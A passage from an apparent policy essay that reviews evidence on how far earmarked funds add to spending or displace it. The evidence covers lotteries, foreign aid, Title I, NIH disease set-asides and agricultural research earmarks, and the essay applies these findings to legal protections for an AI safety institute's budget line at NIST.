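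In the lottery studies, school spending rose by 60 to 80 cents for each new dollar, and the earmark accounted for 20 to 36 of those cents. The first figure applies if a campaign wins an appropriation that would not otherwise have existed and the total budget rises to fit it. The second applies if the total budget was already fixed and the campaign only got part of it reserved. Using the first figure in the second case would overstate the earmark's effect by a factor of about two to four.

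### Foreign aid, and money that never enters the books

Aid donors worry especially about fungibility because they often pay for things that the recipient government also buys. In data for 108 countries from 1990 to 2003, an extra dollar of health aid was associated with only 26 cents more government spending on health. For education aid, the figure was close to zero. Governments appeared to be using most of the money for other purposes.

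Much of this apparent displacement comes from how aid is recorded. Suppose a donor spends $10 million hiring doctors and building a clinic itself. Economists call this off-budget aid, because the money never passes through the government's budget, so the government's health spending doesn't change. A researcher who expects recorded health spending to rise by $10 million will conclude that the government diverted all of it, even though every dollar went into health. With off-budget aid, unchanged government spending means no displacement, and only a fall is evidence of it.

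Training, scholarships and consultants, which donors mostly pay for directly, made up more than 70 per cent of education aid and about 40 per cent of health aid in the countries studied. An estimate that combines this aid with aid paid to governments is a weighted average of the two kinds' effects, with more weight on whichever kind varies more. The education estimate was therefore bound to be near zero whether or not governments diverted any money.

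Each dollar of education aid paid into the government's budget was associated with $1.21 more education spending, and each dollar of health aid paid this way with 84 cents more health spending. A dollar of directly provided help left the government's own spending in both sectors almost unchanged. This may be because ministries often don't know what donors are buying on their behalf, so they can't adjust to it. Donors may also supply more of a particular thing, such as specialist training, than the government would have bought itself, leaving it little to cut.

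This is encouraging for earmarks, but I would put less weight on the first pair of figures than on the second. Budget aid for education averaged only 0.04 per cent of GDP, so a few countries strongly affect the estimate. Excluding Lesotho lowers the $1.21 to 82 cents, while excluding Tonga instead raises it to $1.51. Comparing year-to-year changes gives slightly negative figures for both sectors, neither distinguishable from zero, although that method may miss governments that respond slowly. The finding on directly provided help is steadier for education than for health, where one estimate that allows for the quality of a country's institutions shows governments cutting about 25 cents of their own spending per dollar.

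None of these estimates fully corrects for donors' preference for willing partners. Comparing countries with one another gives $2.53 of extra education spending per dollar of education aid paid into the budget, while comparing each country with itself over time gives $1.21. Knight found the same kind of fall for roads. The $1.21 may still be too high if donors move their money towards governments that have just decided to spend more on schools.

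It might also matter whether aid goes to governments or to non-governmental organisations. Lu and colleagues reported in 2010 that health aid given to non-governmental organisations raised what governments spent on health from their own resources. In the data for 108 countries, however, support for such organisations was associated with lower government health spending, though the association is less clear once the types of aid are separated. Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury (2021), in *The Flypaper Sticks Even When Aid Travels Overseas*, estimated that a dollar of foreign aid raises the recipient's public spending by at least 21 cents. They looked at public spending as a whole, so their figure isn't comparable with those for health or education.

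Public AI safety institutes can also receive off-budget help, such as computing time lent by a company or a researcher's salary paid by a charity. If the company or charity stopped helping once public money arrived, an evaluator who looked only at appropriations would count all the new money as additional.

### When the money is withdrawn

Cutting an earmark can reveal displacement that went unnoticed when the earmark grew. If the agency then replaces the lost money from its own funds, it was probably willing to pay for the work all along, and the earmark had been adding less to spending than it seemed.

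The evidence is mixed on whether governments respond to grant cuts as they do to increases. Shama Gamkhar and Wallace Oates, whose work is included in Crowley and Hoffer's survey, found that US state and local governments responded in much the same way to cuts and increases in federal grants from 1953 to 1991. Studies of Flemish municipalities and Italian health spending found that responses to cuts and increases differed. Steven Deller and Craig Maher found that Wisconsin's municipalities tended to replace lost aid with their own money for roads and waste disposal, but less so for libraries, parks and cultural services.

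AI safety work would survive the loss of its budget line only if the agency's managers saw it as a necessity, much like waste disposal. That seems doubtful for a new programme that outsiders asked for. If they don't see it that way, the earmark has been funding a lot of additional work that will end when the earmark does.

### Which of these cases look like a safety institute?

The table gives the main estimates. Estimates from studies that measured all public spending can't show whether the money stuck to any one purpose.

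| Setting | Spending measured | Cents per extra dollar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish municipalities, aid for population loss | All municipal | 100 | No one purpose to track |
| US states, 1986 tax windfall | All state | 40 | No one purpose to track |
| US school districts, poverty grants | Schools | 100 in year one, little after three years | Small recipients with their own taxes |
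| US states, tobacco settlement | Tobacco control | 20 | Money was not reserved |
| US highway grants, 1983–97, political instruments | Highways | 12 | Very imprecise |
| US highway grants, 1983–2019, formula instruments | Highways | 116 in the same year, 124 to 133 over six years | Formula may partly follow demand |
| US highway grants, 2009 stimulus | Highways | 80 in first full year, 200 to 300 by 2012 | A single deep recession |
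| State income tax reserved for education | Education | 56 | Compares unlike states |
| State sales tax reserved for education | Education | 23, possibly zero | Compares unlike states |
| State lotteries reserved for schools | Schools | 60 to 80, of which 20 to 36 due to the earmark | States chose their own earmarks |
| Education aid paid into the budget | Education | 82 to 151 | A few countries drive it |
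| Health aid paid into the budget | Health | About 84 | Donors may pick willing governments |

The highway estimates are the most thorough, but highway grants are probably the least similar to funding for a safety institute. States had large road budgets of their own before the grants arrived, and unlike NIST they could cut taxes. The fading effect Gordon found also came mostly through local tax cuts, so her three-year figure doesn't show how long money would stay in a budget line inside NIST.

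Lotteries are a better match for AI safety budgets because one legislature controls both the earmarked money and the general funds. The main difference is that schools already received a lot of general money that the legislature could withdraw. Agencies had spent little on testing advanced AI, so more of the money earmarked for it should stick than the 60 to 80 cents per dollar that reached schools. The lottery figures may be about right for NIST's older work on AI measurement.

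Tobacco control also resembles AI safety in being a small cause that made up a tiny part of the recipients' budgets. CAISI's $10 million is less than 1 per cent of NIST's research account. States could spend the settlement money on anything, and they still put 20 cents of each dollar into tobacco control, so that is roughly what a favoured small cause got without an earmark.

Uganda's school funding may be the most useful warning for an institute inside a larger department, whose money has to pass through offices it doesn't control. The amount that reached schools rose from 15 to 85 cents of each dollar after the recipients could see how much they were owed. A parent department could take a similar cut through overheads, and CAISI's supporters would need to see its spend plan as well as its appropriation to notice.

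## Can legal conditions stop the money from replacing existing spending?

A legislature can attach legal conditions to its money to prevent displacement. Most of these conditions control how an agency spends the new money, but few stop it from cutting its other spending on the same purpose.

### Floors and ceilings

An earmark can set a minimum level of spending, called a floor, or a maximum, called a ceiling. Neither depends on what the agency spent the year before, so an agency can meet a floor with work it was already doing.

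*Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists both a spending ceiling and a spending floor for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a leading funder of US university research. The committee offered up to $200 million for a network of regional innovation centres, and not less than $255 million for EPSCoR, a programme for states that win few federal research grants. It also wanted those states to get 17 per cent of NSF's research funding "to the maximum extent practicable", wording too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

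A floor is strongest when Congress writes it into the act itself. An agency that spends the reserved money on something else then violates the purpose statute, even if it could have paid for that use from the rest of the account. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2017 that the Forest Service had violated the statute by spending money reserved for buying aircraft on other things.

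Many amounts appear only in the explanatory statement that the committees publish alongside an act. GAO's *Department of Energy—Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (2026) explains that such a statement generally doesn't bind an agency unless the act clearly adopts its figures. The Energy Department's act did adopt them, but the department reported that it had $487.9 million for geothermal technology in fiscal 2025, when the binding table allowed $118 million.

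A budget document doesn't prove how an agency spent its money, so GAO also looked at spending data. Programmes in five of the department's accounts seemed to have gone over their ceilings. GAO couldn't say whether this broke the law, because the department might have used money left over from earlier years and hadn't given enough information about where the money came from. Congress's own auditors couldn't settle the question, so a campaign group checking on a $10 million line has little chance of settling a similar one.

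The act that funds NIST uses weaker wording. Section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee (Congressional Record, 2026). Such a statement is still legislative history, so by GAO's reasoning section 4 alone probably doesn't turn the figures into law. The $55 million floor for NIST's AI work is in the explanatory statement, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST has good reason to respect the floor, since the committees that wrote it also write next year's budget.

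NSF's conduct in 2026 suggests that an agency with other priorities may breach a limit on its cuts. Congress had directed that no NSF directorate should lose more than 5 per cent relative to fiscal 2024. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) reported that in June the agency took $200 million from biology and cut one unit of its mathematics and physical sciences directorate by 30 per cent. The biology cut appears to breach the limit, since that directorate spent only about $820 million in fiscal 2024. The limit applied to whole directorates, so the unit's cut alone doesn't show a breach. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme that its 2026 budget hadn't included.

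### Separate accounts and ring-fences

Congress can also give a programme its own account. Managers can often move money between activities within one account (reprogramming), but they need authority from Congress to transfer it between accounts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes. A separate account would therefore stop a parent agency from spending the programme's money on something else without that authority. The agency could still close an older safety team that it paid for out of its general research account.

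A separate account doesn't stop the president from cancelling the money either. NSF has one for major equipment and facilities, and Congress gave it $234 million for fiscal 2025, labelled as emergency funding. President Trump cancelled the money after deciding that the needs weren't emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

In Britain the usual device is a ring-fence, a part of a department's budget that the department can't move to other uses without the Treasury's consent. In the 2010 Spending Review the government ring-fenced the science budget at £4.6 billion a year in cash while cutting most departments, but inflation reduced its value each year. The ring-fence also left out most spending on research buildings and equipment, which the government cut heavily. A ring-fence can also fail if a department uses the protected money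 for costs that other budgets used to cover.

### Rules about the recipient's own money

A "maintenance of effort" rule, as it is called in the US, penalises a recipient that cuts its own spending after a grant arrives. The best-studied example is in Title I, the federal school programme described earlier. A district loses some of its grant if its spending from state and local revenue falls below 90 per cent of the previous year's, measured either per pupil or in total, as the district chooses.

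Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending*, explained why this rule rarely matters. Title I provided about 2 per cent of the average district's spending in 1992, and close to 10 per cent in the 1 per cent of districts that relied on it most. The increase in any one year was much smaller. Suppose a district raises $98 million from state and local sources and its Title I grant grows by $1 million. It could cut its own revenue by $1 million, or even $9 million, and still comply. Each cut also lowers the limit for the following year, so a district that cut 10 per cent a year for three years would be at 73 per cent of its starting point without breaking the rule.

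A rule that money must "supplement, not supplant" other funds goes further, because it forbids displacement outright. Congress added enforcement rules to Title I after audits and complaints in the program's early years. In one 1970 complaint, lawyers accused a New Mexico district of spending Title I money on arts and crafts on the theory that they improved children's "small muscle" coordination. An auditor can catch a case like that, but it is much harder to show that a district would have hired a reading teacher itself if the federal money hadn't come.

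Matching grants are harder to undo, because a recipient that withdraws its own money loses some of the grant. Smart and Bird point out that this advantage mostly disappears when the grant has an upper limit. Suppose a legislature adds a dollar for each dollar an agency spends on safety, up to $10 million. An agency that would have spent $4 million without the grant can now buy more safety work at half price until its own spending reaches $10 million. An agency that would have spent $12 million without the grant collects the full $10 million and can cut its own spending by $2 million without losing any of it. Matching without a limit avoids this problem, but the legislature can't know in advance what the programme will cost.

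### What happened to Title I money

Poor districts get more Title I money and also have less money of their own, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the grant with the effect of poverty. Gordon avoided this problem by using census updates, which changed grants suddenly while actual poverty changed gradually. The 1990 census figures entered the formula in the 1993 school year.

She calculated what each district's 1993 grant would have been under the old and new counts, holding the rest of the formula fixed. She then used the difference to predict the actual change in the grant. The sample had 7,047 districts, about half due to gain and half to lose. She also allowed for each district's earlier revenue trends. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra Title I dollar, in cents per pupil.

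| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | 83 | 103 | 93 |
| State revenue | 35 | 47 | 25 |
| Local revenue | −20 | −95 | −121 |
| All revenue | 98 | 54 | −4 |
| Spending on teaching | 140 | 96 | 12 |

In the first year, districts increased spending on teaching by more than the grant and cut 43 cents per grant dollar from support services such as administration and transport. Gordon suggests that a district whose grant nearly covers a new teacher may add some of its own money to hire one. After that year, local taxpayers gradually reduced their own contributions to offset the grant.

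The fall in local revenue is the best-supported result, with a margin of error in the third year of about 55 cents to $1.88 per grant dollar. The margin for total revenue runs from a loss of 96 cents to a gain of 88 cents, so some of the increase from the grant may well have lasted. In the year before the census update, districts were already raising 78 cents more in local revenue for each grant dollar they were about to gain, though that could be chance. Gordon found this reassuring because the trend ran in the opposite direction from her result. But if the earlier rise was temporary, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

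She concluded that stricter enforcement wouldn't have helped, because most districts had defeated the law's purpose while staying within the 90 per cent rule.

Title I did better in its first years in the South, where it raised school spending by 50 cents per dollar, according to *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013). An earlier version, *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, found an average increase of 46 cents, but nearly a full dollar in districts with little room to cut their own contribution. This is what one would expect from the binding earmarks described earlier, because a district can't withdraw money it wasn't spending.

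Two other studies, by Wilbert van der Klaauw (2008) and Jordan Matsudaira and colleagues (2012), compared schools just above and below the cut-off for Title I money in large city districts. The officials who decide how much each school gets in these districts are more like the managers of a research agency than a town's taxpayers are. Schools that qualified didn't end up with significantly more to spend per pupil, partly because districts moved other funds for disadvantaged children to schools that had missed out.

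The newest study, Lee's *Supplanting or Supplementing* (2026), has more hopeful results. It used data from 2008 to 2017 to compare districts just above and below 15 per cent child poverty, where one part of Title I begins. Districts above the line showed no clear drop in local revenue, but they spent 6 to 7 per cent less on buildings and equipment. Lee argues that day-to-day spending is protected because states now guarantee a minimum budget and require a local contribution, but most of these rules don't cover construction. The government also now updates its poverty counts every year, so districts can't plan around a once-a-decade jump.

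This explanation is plausible, but the estimates don't support it well. Crossing the cutoff brought a district only about $8 more per pupil. The estimated change in local revenue ranges from a fall of $141 to a rise of $227, so it can't show whether districts offset the full $8 or added to it. Spending on buildings was $85 per pupil lower. A district has no obvious reason to cut construction by more than ten dollars to offset one dollar of grant, so the gap probably has some other cause as well.

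### Money that nobody spends

All of these conditions depend on the agency spending the money. NSF committed $6.4 billion to research in fiscal 2026, down 23 per cent from $8.3 billion the year before, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). Van Deelen put the agency's budget only 3 per cent lower that year, so appropriations alone would not have shown most of the drop. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in fiscal 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026.

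AIP estimates that more than $1 billion was held back, while The New York Times reported $1.4 billion. In August the White House budget office expected NSF to carry $1.7 billion of research money into the new year. NSF has two years to spend its research appropriations, so the money isn't lost yet. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, noted that NSF, unlike some other agencies, didn't have to return it to the Treasury in September.

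An NSF spokesperson said the agency had carried over funds for priorities that fit the administration's wider plans. Earlier in the year, Nature reported that NSF was holding back about $1 billion for the White House science office's Grand Research Challenges initiative. If the money goes there, it will have come from grants that researchers would otherwise have received in 2026, but no cut will appear in any appropriations table.

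The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, spent all of its roughly $34 billion budget for outside research in the same year. Noam Ross, a co-founder of the tracking group Grant Witness, attributes this to the limits and directions that Congress wrote into its spending bills. He may be right, but an agency that must return unspent money also has a stronger motive to spend it.

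Withholding money that Congress has appropriated is called impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows it only in limited circumstances and requires the president to notify Congress. In *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, an October 2026 decision, GAO's auditors found that the health department had broken this law. The department had laid off the staff who handled grants at one of its research agencies, and the agency then awarded fewer grants.

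The agency's money came as a lump sum, and GAO accepted that managers could choose which of the permitted programmes to fund, but they couldn't decline to spend the money. This protects total research spending better than it protects spending on any particular field. If a safety programme has no legally binding minimum, an agency that dislikes it could lawfully spend the money on something else in the same account.

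GAO also found in August 2025 that NIH had illegally delayed spending. GAO's findings aren't legally binding (Washington Examiner, *Trump violated law by canceling NIH grants, government watchdog says*), so they matter mainly if Congress or a court acts on them.

The president can also ask Congress to cancel money permanently, which is called a rescission, and the administration may legally withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If the request comes in the last weeks of the fiscal year, the money can expire before the 45 days are up. In late September 2026 the administration cancelled nearly $1 billion, mostly for programmes serving refugees and unaccompanied minors (PBS News, *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*, 2026). Senators from both parties called the cancellation illegal (Miller, *Trump rescinds nearly $1B in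 funds approved by Congress*, 2026). Science wasn't the main target, but money for a small AI centre would be no safer if it expired on the same date.

Congress has mostly responded by asking for more information. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes new reporting and notification rules in the Senate's drafts, none of which are law yet. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the Senate Appropriations Committee asks for monthly lists of late grant renewals at health and education agencies. It also continues a requirement that each agency submit an operating plan within 45 days of the act. That plan becomes the baseline for judging later shifts of money, so an agency that had already dropped its old safety team when it wrote the plan would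 have no change to report.

### What would suit an AI safety line?

The simplest change for CAISI would be to replace "up to $10 million" with "not less than $10 million" and to put the words in the act. Even supporters tend to overlook the difference between a ceiling and a floor. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), for example, described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre. A floor would give NIST less flexibility. If CAISI couldn't hire enough good testers in a year, NIST would have to spend the money on something less useful before it expired.

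Congress could make that easier by giving NIST two years to spend the money, but officials might then hold it back, as NSF officials did.

NIST can still meet an ordinary spending floor by relabeling existing work. To prevent that, Congress would have to set the floor high enough to cover both existing and new work. If NIST already spent $5 million on safety, Congress would need a floor of $15 million to add $10 million. This requires an agreed figure for existing spending, which would soon be out of date.

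A keep-up-spending rule modelled on Title I's, which requires 90 per cent of past spending to be maintained, would not stop NIST from cutting existing research to make room for CAISI if it applied to the whole research account. It would permit a cut of about $125 million, more than 12 times CAISI's budget line. Applied only to the $55 million for AI research and measurement, it would still permit a cut of $5.5 million. Only a rule close to 100 per cent would be effective, and it would oblige NIST to keep paying for older AI projects that its own scientists might want to replace with safety work.

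A separate account would be the strongest protection against NIST's own managers, but CAISI would find it harder to share staff, computers and laboratory space with the rest of NIST. A $10 million account would also be easy for a hostile administration to single out.

A matching requirement seems poorly suited to NIST. The agency would have to take its share from its other laboratories, so the rule would displace more of the other research. The obvious outside partners are AI companies, which would be paying for tests of their own models. A supplement-not-supplant rule makes more sense for university grants than for a team inside NIST, because a university at least has separate accounts for an auditor to compare.

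Each of these rules protects safety spending by leaving managers less room elsewhere. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026), a long-time advocate for the agency, complains that Congress imposed many obligations on NSF over twenty years without funding them. The squeeze on other work gets worse when budgets fall. If floors cover $40 million of a $100 million account and Congress cuts the total by 10 per cent, the unprotected work drops from $60 million to $50 million, a cut of 17 per cent.

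## Do other research fields lose when one field gets dedicated money?

Research budgets often grow, sometimes because one field is popular, so dedicated money for one field doesn't always come out of the others. If the total budget rose by at least as much as the favoured field's, no other field had to take a cut in cash, though the others might still have received more without the favoured field's dedicated money.

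NIH, the US funder of medical research, offers some of the best-documented cases, because patients' groups have fought over its budget for decades.

### A fixed share for AIDS

In the early 1990s, NIH and Congress agreed to set aside 10 per cent of NIH's budget for AIDS research. Patients at the time survived for less than a year on average (Pesquisa FAPESP, *Less funding for AIDS*). By 2015 the share was worth about $3 billion a year, and critics complained that AIDS got more than diseases that did greater harm in the US, such as heart disease (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *What does a disease deserve?*, 2015).

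When the NIH budget grows, a fixed share gives AIDS a tenth of the increase, which leaves less for other diseases. In a flat year, it gives AIDS nothing extra. Dedicated AIDS money also helped to change how NIH divided the rest of its budget. The sociologist Rachel Best studied funding for 53 diseases and found that advocates for other diseases protested that they received fewer "dollars per death". According to ScienceBlog's summary of her study, policymakers then pressed NIH to match funding more closely to mortality, although NIH officials preferred scientific criteria.

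In 2014, Congress left the instruction to spend 10 per cent on AIDS research out of NIH's budget. The following year NIH's director, Francis Collins, called the argument for keeping the set-aside "not a defensible one", according to a news report reposted by KNUST, a Ghanaian university. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Trans-NIH AIDS Research Budget Justification* shows that AIDS research funding stayed between $2.98 billion and $3.00 billion a year up to fiscal 2017. It therefore fell only after adjusting for inflation, while other research received nearly all the growth in NIH's budget.

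The charity amfAR's *Lifting All Boats* estimates that dropping the instruction to spend a tenth of NIH's budget on AIDS cost HIV research $600 million over 2014–17. That is about $150 million a year, or roughly 5 per cent of the AIDS budget and 0.5 per cent of NIH's other spending. amfAR campaigns for more HIV research, but its figure is plausible. Senate appropriators planned to add $2 billion to NIH's roughly $30 billion for fiscal 2016, and a tenth of that larger total would have been $200 million more than AIDS got.

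By the end, the rule reserving NIH money for AIDS was probably displacing about $150 million a year of other research, not the full $3 billion. NIH kept giving AIDS more than 9 per cent of its budget after the rule ended. This may be partly because most grants run for several years and officials knew that AIDS groups were still watching.

Some of the money also paid for work that other fields could use. In the fiscal 2017 figures, nearly a quarter of the AIDS total is in a category for basic research, health disparities and training. After the set-aside ended, NIH moved research not directly related to HIV infection down its list of AIDS priorities, which suggests that AIDS money had paid for a good deal of general biology.

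### Alzheimer's and a growing total

Patients' groups hoped to share the money that cuts to AIDS research would free. Health Rising, a blog about chronic fatigue syndrome, calculated that a 10 per cent cut would free $300 million. It also expected Alzheimer's funding to rise by 30 to 50 per cent, which together with a new brain research initiative would use up about $500 million. The AIDS cut did not happen in those years, but Alzheimer's funding rose far more than the blog expected.

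NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from about $0.6 billion in fiscal 2015 to more than $3 billion in fiscal 2021. NIH's whole budget rose from about $30 billion to about $43 billion over the same years. Dementia research therefore took roughly a fifth of the growth, and the rest of NIH had around $10 billion more than before. Inflation offset some of that gain, but far from all of it.

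Whether other fields lost depends on what Congress would have done without the dedicated dementia money. If it would have added $13 billion anyway, dementia research took about $2.6 billion a year that research on cancer, diabetes and other diseases would otherwise have shared. If Congress added some of the money because voters worry about dementia, other fields lost less, and may even have gained. A little evidence supports the second possibility. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2015, a senator defending the $2 billion increase said that more people were living with Alzheimer's and cancer, and that NIH's purchasing power had fallen by about 22 per cent over the past decade. He was using particular diseases to argue for a bigger budget for all of NIH. This evidence is weak, though, because politicians mention diseases voters worry about whether or not doing so changes any votes.

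A table of dementia funding before and after would look the same whether the money was new, came from other fields, or reflected NIH counting more of its existing work as dementia research. A grant to study ageing brain cells may qualify depending on how the applicant words it, and dedicated money gives applicants a reason to choose wording that qualifies.

### Lobbying for rare diseases

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2014) studied smaller campaigns than those for AIDS and Alzheimer's. It compared lobbying with NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, according to NYU Stern, where Hegde teaches. More lobbying was associated with more "soft earmarks", which are requests by members of Congress that NIH study a particular disease. These requests have no legal force, but NIH's special grant competitions for chosen diseases tended to follow them. NIH's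 other grants, more than two-thirds of the total, showed no relation to the requests.

Lobbying brought rare-disease programmes 3 to 15 per cent more new money each year, according to a Nature passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014). Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying rose with the harm a disease does. Lobbying was also more likely to be associated with changes in funding where the science was promising, so lobbyists may have been giving officials useful information. If so, the money moved to better projects, and the fields that lost it had weaker claims.

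That is possible, but the study followed the winners and doesn't identify which grants NIH turned down to pay for the extra ones. NIH's total budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, easily enough to cover the gains for rare diseases, and then stagnated. When the budget is flat, money that an institute sets aside for a special competition reduces what it can award in the open one. The journalist Virginia Hughes, writing in Nature Medicine in 2013, described disease advocacy as a zero-sum game once budgets shrink. So the same lobbying could have taken almost no money from other fields in 2001 and nearly the full amount it won in 2007, a difference that an average over the whole period would hide.

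NIH staff also broaden Congress's requests. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader funding call covering many dangerous bacteria and viruses. Some of the money that supporters of Zika research won will have gone to research on other infections.

### Earmarks for universities

Earmarks in the narrow US sense often go to named universities, which then don't have to compete for the money. Other scientists review most proposals for federal research grants, a process called peer review, and earmarks skip it. They reached a record $1.67 billion in 2001, or 10 per cent of federal research money for universities, reports Payne, in *Do Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?*

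Payne used data on research and doctoral universities from 1980 to 1998. She treated earmarks as a stock of capital, because many of them pay for buildings and laboratories, and compared each university with itself as its stock grew. An additional $1 million raised a university's output by 21 to 42 articles a year, or 8 to 14 per cent, but lowered citations per article by 9 to 57 per cent. Earmarks for agricultural research, often small separate projects, had no detectable effect on the number of articles or on citations per article.

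The gain in articles looks implausibly large, because it implies that one extra article costs at most $48,000, even before counting the articles that the same laboratory produces in later years. Universities that were already expanding may have been better at winning earmarks, which Payne tried to correct for with instrumental variables. Her two lists of earmarks, one from bills and committee reports and the other from the agencies that paid the money, were also only weakly correlated for the years they share.

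Her results cover only what the recipients produced, so they don't show how much the money would have produced elsewhere, though the fall in citations suggests that scientific quality suffers when earmarks replace peer-reviewed grants. *The Effect of Academic Earmarking on the Distribution of Federal Research*, a 2007 doctoral thesis at the University of Tennessee, found that earmarks generally added to peer-reviewed money across the government, but within individual programmes they sometimes used up money that scientists would otherwise have competed for. One would expect this if Congress can raise an agency's total but a programme manager can't. The thesis also found that winning earmarks generally didn't help a university win other federal money, which weakens the usual defence that earmarks help weaker universities catch up.

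The Agriculture Department has the longest record of earmarked research grants. Its "special grants" began in fiscal 1969 with $1 million for cotton research and $400,000 for soybeans. Law, Tonon and Miller explain in *Earmarked* that appropriators list these projects in a report that Congress never votes on. The department almost always advised ending them, but an official said it had never gone against the appropriators' recommendations, because it feared smaller budgets later. The table shows the department's support for outside research in millions of constant 1984 dollars.

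| Year | Formula funds for states | Peer-reviewed grants | Special grants | Contracts and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 143.2 | 0 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 165.3 |
| 1980 | 147.0 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 60.7 | 230.5 |
| 1990 | 154.6 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 44.5 | 262.6 |
| 1994 | 144.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 292.2 |
| 2002 | 121.0 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 | 233.4 |

From 1970 to 1994, special grants grew by about $43 million and total funding by about $127 million, roughly three times as much. Total funding then fell by a fifth. Special grants fell by 28 per cent, a steeper drop than in the rest of the funding as a whole, while peer-reviewed grants held steady. These figures do not suggest that earmarks displaced peer-reviewed grants within the department.

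Law and his co-authors worry more about the department's total research budget, which grew by 0.7 per cent a year after inflation between 1983 and 2003, against 2.43 per cent at NSF and 5.37 per cent at NIH. Over twenty years, those rates give increases of about 15, 62 and 185 per cent. They suspect that politicised grants lowered the quality of the department's science and made Congress less willing to pay for it. If so, earmarks cost agricultural science far more than the $34 million that went to special grants in 2002. The evidence is thin, though. Law and colleagues concede that rising health costs and falling food prices could explain the difference. The causation could also run the other way, since scientists in a stagnant field have more reason to ask a congressman for help.

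### Moving scientists costs more than moving money

These cases are all measured in dollars, but researchers don't always move with the money. A field can lose funding and keep its researchers, who describe their work differently in the next grant application. A new field can also receive a budget that few qualified people want.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topic. NIH funds most research through open applications, in which scientists choose what to propose, but it also issues requests for applications, each with a set topic and dedicated money. Myers studied how scientists' decisions to answer these requests depended on the amount of money offered and how close the topic was to their earlier work.

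He measured closeness by comparing the text of each request with the scientist's past publications. The method scores two documents, a and b, as

similarity(a, b) = the sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The weight w(j, a) increases with how often document a uses topic j and with how rare the topic is across the literature. Two papers that both often mention an unusual virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss "cells".

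Myers then treated each request as a contest that scientists can choose to enter. The expected payoff is the money a scientist might win minus the cost of preparing a bid, and both depend on how similar the topic is to the scientist's earlier work. The payoff falls as the scientist expects more rivals, so Myers also modelled how many others would enter. If scientists turn down large sums for unfamiliar topics and compete for small sums on topics close to their own work, Myers can use those choices to estimate how much money they would need to change topics.

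Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation away from past work took a fourfold increase in expected funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is a small move. Myers's appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The nearer next project is a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and the average one is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need four times the expected grant money to choose the HIV-related project. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, and that money had a much smaller influence.

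The estimate could be too high or too low. Congress often favours topics after lobbying on scientifically promising diseases, which scientists may already like. NIH staff told Myers that they also use these requests to fill gaps, which scientists may have left because they find the topics unattractive. Myers checked for both problems but could not directly observe how much each scientist liked a topic.

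Myers found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than offset the fourfold cost of dedicated money.

On these figures, a project close to a scientist's existing work carries expected funding of about $330,000 a year, and one a step further away about $1.3 million. So $10 million a year could attract roughly 30 projects from people already near a new field, or seven or eight from people one step away. If the same ratio held for a second step, the same money would attract only about two projects. A new field will therefore draw mostly on closely related fields at first, and those fields will lose people as well as money. For AI safety, that means machine learning more than fields such as virology, though testing models for biological dangers also requires virologists.

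Newer studies disagree about how long the effect lasts. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won US clean energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. The winners' later papers moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, an Energy Department programme that deliberately recruits newcomers, and smaller under NSF's general calls. According to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, the Research on Research Institute in London followed scientists in Switzerland and Norway before, during and after targeted grants, and concluded that the grants didn't change what they studied in the longer term. Both could be right if scientists follow the money while it lasts and then return to their earlier topics.

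*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting papers in EU and NIH health programmes. It found that the programmes clearly reshaped the projects but had less effect on the papers. A table of grants by field will therefore tend to overstate both how much the favoured field gained and how much the others lost.

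Training new people instead of converting established researchers avoids only some of these problems. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants who try to change discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, but this helps little in a young field, where few people can write such letters.

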